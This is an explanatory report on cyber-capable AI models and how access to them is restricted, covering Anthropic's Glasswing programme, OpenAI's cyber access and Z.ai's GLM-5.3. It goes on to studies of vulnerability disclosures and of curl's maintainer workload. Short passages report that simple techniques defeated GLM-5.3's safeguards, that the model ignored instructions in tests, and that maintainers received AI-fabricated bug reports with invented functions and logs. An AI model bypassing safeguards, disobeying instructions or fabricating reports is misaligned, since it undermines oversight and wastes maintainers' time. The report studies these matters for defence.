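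In April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer security requests. GPT-5.4-Cyber can analyse compiled software without the source code. Vendors usually deliver programs in compiled form, so this is useful to a bank that wants to check a product it bought.

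Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as focusing less on limiting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them. Tarre's *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (2026) reported that OpenAI committed $10 million in credits. That was a tenth of Anthropic's commitment, although OpenAI's programme was meant to reach far more people.

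Vetted users of GPT-5.5 met fewer refusals when they used it to find and triage vulnerabilities, analyse malware and test patches. OpenAI still blocked requests to steal passwords, hide inside a system or exploit somebody else's machines. From 1 June it required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection, which makes it harder for an attacker who can't pass the identity check to take over the account of someone who has.

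In August, Anthropic and OpenAI still required organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Their approaches had also become more similar. Anthropic started with a short list of important organisations and later added identity checks for everyone else, while OpenAI started with identity checks and later added stronger models for a smaller group. A defender that one company turns down can at least apply to the other.

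### The case for a head start

Anthropic defends restricting access by arguing that attackers will eventually get equally strong models, so maintainers of widely used components should get them first because their fixes can protect everyone else. It warned in April that comparable abilities would soon spread, possibly to developers not committed to releasing them safely.

In June Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) later said in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post published by Anthropic, that the limited release had given trusted defenders a head start in which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

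Anthropic conceded in the same post that the head start was over. "But those models have now arrived," it wrote about GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later. By Anthropic's account, Glasswing members therefore had less than five months before anyone could download a comparable model.

Members can find many flaws in a five-month head start, but whether those flaws are fixed in that time depends on how quickly maintainers can handle the reports and users can install the patches. In June, Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck and said it would gradually shift its support towards that work. The argument for restricting access is weaker if members only accumulate reports during the head start, because the flaws will still be there when it ends.

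The argument also depends on what wider release would have done. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research organisation, concluded that if Mythos-level abilities were widely available, everyone would probably have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. Few organisations in the supply chain could have sped up that much in April. Delaying wider release by a few months helps them somewhat, even if they never use the restricted model.

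### The case against a private gatekeeper

The main objection is that a private company is choosing whom to protect. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers", and the lobbying it reported shows that many organisations valued access. A security company that gets the strongest model early can find more flaws and impress more customers than a competitor that doesn't. Nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the 150 organisations admitted in June were those most in need, because Anthropic published neither its estimates for each of them nor a list of those it had turned down.

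Z.ai made a version of this objection when it launched GLM-5.3. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that it wanted advanced defensive tools to be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not controlled by a few companies with closed models. Z.ai is a competitor and gains customers if people agree. But Zemlin of the Linux Foundation, a Glasswing partner, had already raised a similar concern about maintainers being left without the tools.

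Anthropic has since published much more about its criteria. A firm that carries out test attacks for customers can support an application for Red Team Access with a recent CVE credit, a recognised testing accreditation or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A smaller firm without any of these can instead show, among other things, that it has been registered for a year and employs at least two certified testers. Outsiders can inspect and debate rules like these.

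Anthropic says that meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval, and applicants can't inspect the judgements that go beyond those conditions. The risk that a government might compel access is hard to reduce to a checklist, and reviews for Specialized Access also involve US officials. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but the conditions describe no appeal to anyone outside the company.

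Anthropic also gains influence over the organisations it admits. It can review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. By default, it keeps data from members' use of the models to watch for misuse. In security work, this data could include details of flaws a member has found but not yet fixed. Anthropic has exempted some customers from this data retention, and plans to let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control.

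Security companies depend most on these approvals. Approval covers only work on a company's own software, so a firm that wants to use the models for its customers must apply again for each service it offers. In October Anthropic accepted these applications only for services in which the firm's own staff operate the model. By December it also accepted them for products built on Defense Access, as long as customers could neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It had not opened applications for other products, such as a scanner that customers can question in their own words.

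There are good safety reasons for these limits, because a customer who can direct the model could use it to attack someone. But Anthropic sells its own scanning product, Claude Security, so it is deciding which products other security firms, including some of its competitors, may build on its strongest models. Nothing in its published terms suggests that it has abused this position, but a regulator would still want somebody else to make the decision, or at least review it.

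Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, bringing together companies and public institutions, might be the ideal home for this work in the medium term. It would also have to refuse some applicants and keep some of its reasons private, but it would have no product to sell and could publish how many applicants it refused and on what grounds. As of December, Anthropic still made the decisions, together with the US government in the highest tier.

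### How good are the substitutes?

Restricting a model harms excluded defenders only to the extent that they can't do the same work with something else. Epoch AI's review reached different conclusions about AI's ability to find vulnerabilities and its ability to write exploits for them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit benchmarks into a single index and used it to compare models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On one simulated network used by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the full attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed in all ten.

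Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch traced part of this disagreement to test results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic never gave that version to Glasswing members. Both models also scored near the maximum on several of the benchmarks, so those benchmarks could not distinguish between them.

The evidence was much less clear for finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious published vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. No benchmark at the time could show whether they would have.

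The curl project offered a harder test, because its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview. The new model reported five problems, of which one was a real, low-severity vulnerability and four were false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. This result is probably weak evidence about ordinary software, since few projects have had as much scrutiny as curl. A team that has never scanned its code with a capable model is likely to find many problems with a publicly available one.

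Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage for defenders was probably that it produced fewer false positives and better judged how serious each flaw was, both of which save people's time. If that is right, Anthropic mainly withheld from attackers the skill in which the model was furthest ahead, while excluded defenders lost a tool that would have sped up their work. That favours restriction, but it also leaves excluded defenders with more to check by hand, and they may have the fewest people to do it.

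The security company AISLE has argued that defenders don't need the strongest models. It claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. By June it also claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). AISLE sells AI-powered security tools, so it benefits if customers believe that a well-designed system matters more than access to a restricted model.

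A good reply to AISLE's first claim is that recognising a flaw in a short passage somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase. Almost all the code in a large program is harmless, and a model that correctly flags the one faulty passage may also flag many sound ones. If it wrongly flagged 10% of sound passages, searching 5,000 of them would produce about 500 false alarms.

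The reply doesn't refute the argument, though, because a defender could first use cheap models to narrow down the code, as OpenAI's scout agents did with the Linux kernel, and then test each suspicion automatically. A fair comparison would give AISLE's system and Mythos the same codebase and budget, without pointing either to the flaws, and count confirmed vulnerabilities and false alarms.

Open-weight models are the other substitute, and they have improved quickly. In June, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading US models on benchmarks for investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it costs roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 illegally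 on the outputs of those two models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

Government evaluators measured a larger gap between open and closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The leading open model also changed quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for security work in June.

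GLM-5.3 soon overtook both. The model's description, *GLM-5.3*, reported that it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploit benchmarks. The developers used the same base model and changed only the later stages of training, and they wrote that the model's security skills grew faster than they had expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. During those two weeks it worked with vetted security partners, so Z.ai, too, chose who could use the model first, though only for that period.

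In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) placed GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. If this index is a good guide, Anthropic's claim that comparable models had arrived somewhat overstates GLM-5.3's abilities, although the two models were close on the browser-exploit benchmark described earlier. The index mostly measures exploit writing, and the gap may well be smaller for finding flaws.

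The US government's CAISI had already published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues, who also tested the model's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts, but none worked against Claude models with safeguards. These were Anthropic's tests, and the company has a commercial interest in the comparison. Regardless of the results, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it and remove its controls.

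Open-weight models give attackers and excluded defenders the same tools at the same time. As these models improve, a defender refused access by Anthropic loses less, and restricting Mythos does less to protect the public. The closed models keep improving too, so a developer that restricts each new one can keep its chosen defenders several months ahead. Those defenders have to use that time again with each generation of models.

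A maintainer without access to Mythos can now download GLM-5.3 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. It has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, so most volunteers would have to rent computing power. It is also weaker than the leading closed models at longer tasks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. A defender would have to isolate the model carefully before running it against a working payment system.

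## Does early access to a stronger model make software safer?

Project Glasswing let some large companies search their code with Claude Mythos Preview, while others with similar products could not. This created something close to an experiment, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the two groups. Companies with the model published more than twice as many vulnerabilities as they otherwise would have, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no sign that attackers used the extra flaws, but he could not show that early access had prevented any attacks.

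### How the comparison works

Mosk compared the change in flaw counts in one group with the change in another over the same months, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Counting flaws before and after the launch would not be enough, because people everywhere were starting to hunt for bugs with AI in 2026.

Suppose a company with access to the model published 30 flaws a month before the launch and 90 afterwards, while a company without access went from 10 to 15, a 50% increase. If the first company's count would also have risen by 50% without the model, it would have reached 45, so access explains only the doubling from 45 to 90. The companies can differ in size and in how openly they report flaws, but the comparison assumes that both counts would have grown by the same percentage without the launch, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

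The firms with access in Mosk's study are the eleven launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. He mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo, and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models seven months before the launch, so none of them could join later. Mosk counted the vulnerabilities published each month in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic's terms also bar Russian firms, but the nine in the data had only 10 published vulnerabilities that year, so adding them did not change the result.

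A second comparison group contains 26 large companies from outside China that were not members at the launch, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and SAP. This group resembles the Glasswing firms more closely than the first group does. But some of these companies may have joined when Anthropic expanded the project in June, so the comparison covers only the two months to the end of May.

### What the companies disclosed

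Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm had 29 published vulnerabilities a month. That number rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month. With only 13 firms in the group, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere between 45% and 230%.

The change varied widely between firms. Microsoft's published vulnerabilities rose from about 100 a month before the launch to 592 a month from June to September, and Google's rose from 70 to 671. The Linux Foundation's count ended up almost where it began. JPMorgan Chase had no published vulnerabilities, so the study can't show what the model did for a bank's private code. Mosk's main calculation weights every firm equally. An alternative that gives more weight to the firms with the most vulnerabilities yields a roughly threefold increase.

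High-impact flaws rose by about 150%, or 23 more per firm per month, so the additional flaws were not mostly trivial. Mosk counts a flaw as high-impact if its potential damage scores above the median for all published vulnerabilities, a much looser test than the official "critical" rating. Flaws that an attacker can use over a network without an account roughly doubled. Memory errors, which a crash can confirm, rose by about 90%, but other kinds, including missing permission checks and weak cryptography, rose slightly more.

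Companies could also have produced a surge by publishing old reports they had never dealt with. To check this, Mosk measured how long each CVE number had been reserved before the details appeared. The median wait fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. This makes a backlog of old reports an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that companies fixed flaws quickly, because a company may reserve a number only once its fix is ready.

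The companies' own finds are the clearest sign that the model helped. Their security teams received credit for about 4 flaws per firm per month before access and 32 afterwards, which accounts for about a third of the total rise. Outside reports rose by more, from 18 to 54, though most outsiders did not have Mythos Preview. Some worked for other Glasswing members, but other AI tools probably also explain part of the increase.

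### How much of the rise was due to Mythos Preview?

The estimated effect on disclosures varies considerably with the comparison. Converted into percentages, Mosk's results are:

| Comparison | Period | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | +120% |
| 27 Chinese technology firms selected by name | October 2025 to September 2026 | +90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, allowing for the Glasswing firms' earlier growth | January 2024 to September 2026 | +99% |
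| 267 Chinese firms, allowing for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 | October 2025 to September 2026 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | +40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch a year earlier | October 2024 to September 2025 | −3% |

Anthropic chose its partners for the importance of their software, and such companies tend to have large security teams that might have found more flaws in 2026 even without the model. Mosk's best evidence against this explanation is a test using a false launch date. The false date produced no effect, though it should have produced one if the Glasswing firms' disclosures had simply been growing faster than the Chinese firms'. He also found no clear divergence in the months before the partners got the model, although those monthly figures are noisy enough to hide a modest one. Over the longer period, the Glasswing firms'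 disclosures did grow about 2% a month faster, but adjusting for that still leaves roughly a doubling.

The effect of Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to separate from that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public in February 2026, and Chinese firms could not use it. When Mosk adjusts for Opus 4.6, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls to about 63%. This may be too low, because Mosk attributes March's effect to Opus 4.6, although the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

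The increase was 40% relative to the large non-Chinese firms, with weaker statistical evidence. This doesn't contradict the main result, since the gap between Glasswing and Chinese firms was also fairly small in the first two months and widened later. But much else changed from June onwards. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from 67 vulnerabilities a month in April and May to 719 a month over the summer. If Oracle was among the unnamed organisations that joined in June, its figures support Mosk's conclusion. If it was not, other tools can apparently produce a surge just as large. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in April and a security version in May, and the Chinese firms could use neither. The comparison with Chinese firms therefore measures the advantage of using the leading American models, of which Mythos Preview was the strongest, over using Chinese ones.

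China's mandatory reporting rules, which also restrict what vendors may share abroad, could distort the result too. They date from 2021, so they would bias the comparison only if officials had tightened them around the launch. Mosk looked for signs of tightening and found that disclosures rose instead. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46, and bodies outside the vendors' control published 123, up from 99. More independent researchers were also credited for flaws in Chinese products.

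One gap in the Chinese records, unrelated to the law, comes from VulDB, an independent database that issues many of the CVE numbers for Chinese products. It issued 172 of them in April but only 85, 34 and 18 in the next three months. The drop probably makes the Glasswing firms look somewhat better in those months than they should. Mosk also admits that no public record can reveal flaws that the Chinese authorities kept out of every database.

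Epoch AI's counts confirm the scale of the surge but, without a comparison group, can't identify its cause. *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that large technology organisations published about 1,500 vulnerabilities rated high or critical in June, more than 3.5 times the record for any month before the announcement. Epoch AI later put June at 1,550 and July at about 2,500, five times a revised pre-announcement record of 490. The 21 organisations counted include Microsoft, Google and Apple, but also some that were not launch partners, such as Intel, Samsung and Mozilla.

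The rise also extended far beyond these 21 organisations. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset of all CVEs, records about 1,630 serious flaws a month on average in 2025 and 8,492 in October 2026. Roughly half of July's serious flaws came from outside the 21. Epoch AI thinks part of the increase reflects greater interest in looking for bugs, an effect that is hard to separate from that of better tools because the tools created much of the interest.

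Splitting the same records by who issued them does support Mosk. Lbath and colleagues found that CVEs issued by vendors and projects for their own software rose 2.8 times in the first ten months of 2026, while those issued by third parties rose 1.6 times. In the preceding years, third-party records had grown faster. Vendors already had access to their own code in those years, so the reversal suggests that AI helped the owners of code most. Lbath and colleagues could not determine how much of the rise was due to AI, because few records list the tool used to find the flaw.

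### Did the extra flaws slow down repairs?

A company that finds twice as many flaws might take longer to fix each one. Mosk tested this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, an outside programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and records when each fix appears. These reports arrive whether or not a company has found other flaws itself. Across 658 reports, Glasswing firms did not become slower than other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

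Mosk also examined the next step in the supply chain, the Linux distributions Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE. Their median time from publication of a Glasswing firm's flaw to shipping a fix stayed at one day. They had previously fixed 83% of these flaws within 90 days, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 11 percentage points in that share.

Lbath and colleagues reached a similar conclusion over a longer period. In their sample of Zero Day Initiative cases, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but that quarter had only 28 fixed cases. Both studies use the same programme's records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

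A bigger limitation is that these figures normally include a flaw only after someone has fixed it. Mosk's results imply about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms, or roughly 1,900 in four months. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic said Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The company considered this an undercount because only some partners had answered its survey.

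The two numbers measure different things. Anthropic's figure covers many more organisations, and a flaw in a company's private software may never receive a CVE. Google's threat researchers point out in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) that cloud providers often repair their own systems without requesting one. So most of the 129,000 could be unfixed, or companies could have fixed a large share of them without announcing it. Mosk treats his estimate as a minimum for what the model discovered and suspects that the bottleneck in fixing flaws may be among the unpublished ones. He also has no data on how many users installed the fixes.

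### Where the outside researchers went

Many independent researchers earn "bug bounties", which are payments for valid reports of flaws in companies' software. These researchers did not get access to Mythos Preview, so those who specialised in Microsoft's or Google's code now had to compete with in-house teams that had it. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for finding at least one vulnerability in 2024.

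After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers without that background. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were as likely as before to report something in a given month. Mosk concludes that they moved to other code and did not leave the market. If he is right, companies without access also benefited a little, because experienced researchers turned to their software.

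The changes per person are small. The 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code each found, on average, about one fewer flaw in that code every two years, and about one more in other non-Chinese firms' code every three years. Part of the fall may have had nothing to do with Glasswing. People who find a lot of flaws in one year tend to find fewer later, and these researchers' figures were already falling slowly during 2025.

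Reports from outside to Glasswing firms roughly tripled, so the 57% also doesn't mean that these firms received fewer of them. Most of the increase came from people who had earned no credit in 2024. Lbath and colleagues found the same influx across all software, with 10,326 different finders credited in the first ten months of 2026, against 3,987 a year earlier. Specialists in Microsoft's code may therefore have lost ground to newcomers with publicly available AI as well as to Microsoft's own team, but Mosk's data do not separate the two.

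### A smaller share of exploited flaws, but not fewer

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. Relative to Chinese firms, that share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. The number of attacks may not have fallen, though, because the share also falls if more vulnerabilities are published.

Suppose a company discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit two of them, or 2%. With a better model, the company discloses 250, and attackers again exploit two. Although nobody has prevented an attack, the share exploited falls by 60%, to 0.8%, because the company disclosed 150 more flaws.

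If the extra flaws in the example had been as useful to attackers as the earlier ones, attackers would have exploited five. They still exploited only two, which suggests that publishing more flaws did not give them more flaws they could use. The number exploited would have to fall below two to show that the model prevented attacks.

Mosk's actual counts look much like this example. The number of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms did not change significantly relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Together, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, while their total disclosures rose by at least two thirds.

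These counts are too small to settle much. Mosk says they rule out a doubling of attacks, which is true for all flaws exploited within three months. But the danger in publishing a flaw is that attackers will learn of it and start using it, so the more relevant flaws are those first exploited after publication. For these, his margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 80% to almost a tripling.

The fall in the share is also uncertain, and Mosk himself calls it "suggestive rather than established". It is statistically significant over one month but not three when compared with Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when compared with the large non-Chinese firms. The three-month comparison with Chinese firms is based on 59 exploited flaws at Glasswing firms and eight at Chinese ones. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also appears a median of 175 days after a flaw is published,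 while for Glasswing firms it typically exists on the day of publication.

Most of the fall came from zero-days, which in this study are flaws already under attack when they became public. The probability that a Glasswing firm's flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the other large firms. Companies often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, but a flaw that a model finds by reading code has usually not been used in one, so adding hundreds of these flaws lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that defenders were getting to flaws before attackers did.

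If defenders were finding flaws first, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but so far it has stayed at about four a month for all the Glasswing firms combined. Mosk says the evidence supports "the premise of pre-emption, but not pre-emption itself". He expects any effect to take time, because between April and September attackers mostly used zero-days they had developed before the launch. With so few cases, even a large fall would be hard to detect within six months.

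The benefit also depends on how many of these flaws attackers would otherwise have found. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate from before AI bug-hunting that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, fixing 100 hidden flaws would deny attackers only about six in the first year. Attackers with capable models would presumably find more, which would make the same fixes more valuable.

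A standard scoring system rated the additional flaws about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, and the number with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws that promise the best return. If so, the reassuring result could disappear once AI lets them work through more flaws.

Figures for the software market as a whole look less encouraging. Google's researchers, as Markovic reported, saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. But they recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year, against 127 in all of 2025, which is about two thirds more per month. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. The number of exploited flaws can therefore grow even when attackers exploit a tiny share of those disclosed. These figures cover all vendors,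 so they don't show that Glasswing failed.

Counting only the flaws credited to Anthropic doesn't settle the question either. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 of them, about 0.5% of the year's CVEs, and attackers had exploited two. That count leaves out flaws that Glasswing members found with the model and published without crediting Anthropic, which is why it is much smaller than the roughly 2,800 additional disclosures over six months that Mosk's estimate implies. Two cases are also too few to tell whether attackers find these flaws more or less useful than others.

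## Can open-source maintainers keep up, and do they keep the final say?

Maintainers still decide what goes into open-source code, but many of them can't fix flaws as fast as AI systems report them. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The company reported that by 22 May 2026 the model had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and maintainers had patched 75 of the serious ones.

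Most of the 23,019 suspected flaws had never reached a maintainer, so dividing the 75 patched flaws by that total gives a misleading patch rate of 0.3%.

### From suspected flaws to patches

The model rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these by reproducing the problem and reassessing its severity. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but rated only 1,094 as high or critical. The model had overrated about three in ten of the real flaws, so it identified flaws much more accurately than it rated their severity.

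One of the confirmed flaws, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine to customers. The maintainers have patched the flaw.

Anthropic applied the reviewers' results to all 6,202 findings and estimated that they contained nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. The estimate holds only if the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. If the reviewers started with the most convincing cases, it is too high. The 90.6% figure also doesn't apply to the other 16,817 findings, which the model had rated medium or low.

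Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, but 175 of them had no independent check, only the model's own severity rating. The 530 are therefore not a subset of the 1,752, and the ratio between them isn't meaningful. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws, so part of the delay arose before any maintainer was involved.

The 75 patches can fairly be compared with the 530 reports, which gives a patch rate of 14%. This rate isn't final because many of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic may have missed patches that projects released without announcing them. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but such an average normally leaves out flaws that haven't been patched yet, so it probably understates how long maintainers need.

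Maintainers had patched 97, or about 6%, of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, treated those flaws as part of the more than 10,000 found through Glasswing and calculated that less than 1% of the total had patches. But the 10,000 were serious flaws that partners had found in their own software, while the 1,596 were flaws of every severity from Anthropic's separate scan.

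Companies fixing their own code moved much faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using an ordinary public model. Anthropic attributed much of the difference to open-source fixes usually needing a volunteer and coordinated disclosure. Several maintainers told the company they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

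### The backlog by November

Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the first set in May in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Those totals can be compared with the ones on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) of 2 November. All figures below cover every level of severity.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
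|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but over the same months the number without one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers were fixing far more flaws than before and still falling further behind. They had responded in some way to 3,635 of the reports, leaving more than 1,400 unanswered.

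The security firms had by then reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates as "valid", along with real bugs that a maintainer won't fix, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable. The share of reports that lead to a useful change may therefore be lower than 94%. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

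Human review of suspected flaws has made little progress. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 suspected flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, there were nearly 9,000 more suspected flaws, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more.

Anthropic also found that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings and stopped counting the duplicates, which is why three of the November totals are lower than October's. Maintainers had presumably spent time on at least some of those duplicates, but the dashboard does not show how much.

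### What changed at curl

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, has described in unusual detail what it is like to receive AI-written reports. Curl ran a bug bounty for seven years. According to AISLE, it led to 81 discoveries and over $90,000 in rewards. During 2025, people increasingly sent reports that a language model had made up. Stenberg examined one in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash never happened, and the record of the debugging session was invented.

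Curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne, the platform where it had received them. It returned in March, still without payments, because GitHub had not worked well enough as a replacement, as Stenberg explained in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The reports curl received changed after its return, and by the spring the worthless ones had practically disappeared. In March, however, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) still described maintainers overwhelmed by vague and mistaken reports.

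Ending the payments removed one reason to send rubbish, but the models were also improving quickly, so the two effects can't be separated in curl's case. People still sent good reports without being paid, and sent far more of them than before. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of reports in recent months, and that AI had played some part in every one.

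On one day in May 2026, curl received 18 reports, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 18 May. Later that month, Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quoted Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving at double the 2025 rate and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. In mid-October the rate reached about ten a day. In his letter of 9 October, Stenberg wrote that a record 24 vulnerabilities were awaiting the 14 October release, and that he also had to adapt every fix to three older versions of curl.

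Better reports take longer to handle. A maintainer can reject a report about an invented function in a minute, but an accurate report about an obscure combination of settings can take hours or days to assess. Once someone has confirmed the flaw, fixing it is usually quick. If ten reports arrived each day and each took four hours to assess, the work would occupy five people full-time.

Much of this effort goes into deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg finds AI-written reports typically accurate but much too long. He also finds them poor at judging severity, as he does human reporters. Models try unusual sequences of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. Often no real program would use that sequence, or the fault would appear every time and the programmer would notice it at once.

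Curl has no legal duty to fix anything, but it can't simply ignore such reports because some of its developers sell support contracts that promise secure releases. It also can't refuse to call a real but minor flaw a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026) pointed out in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the CVE programme has an appeals process, and that somebody else will issue a number if curl declines to.

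In the same post, Stenberg announced a bigger change. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and has kept only the serious ones private. He described the aim as "to not drown". Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. The team hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes before a release. Before the change, researchers waited for each set of fixes to appear, then used AI to search them for omissions. Stenberg admitted that the policy gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws, but he saw no way to avoid this.

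Curl now also limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time, whether or not they use AI, according to Stenberg's letter of 24 October. Contributors had begun to submit many more changes made with AI, often with long generated explanations, and Stenberg suspected that some did not understand the code their agents produced.

The early signs are mixed but fairly good. In one week of November, curl received only eight reports, and none was a vulnerability. By then it had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Of the fourteen people who had contributed at least ten changes, five were newcomers. Many contributors had some help from AI, and Stenberg wrote in his letter of 21 November that he was spending more time than usual reviewing other people's work. So the flood has brought curl new helpers as well as new work, although most open-source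 projects are much less famous and may not attract as many.

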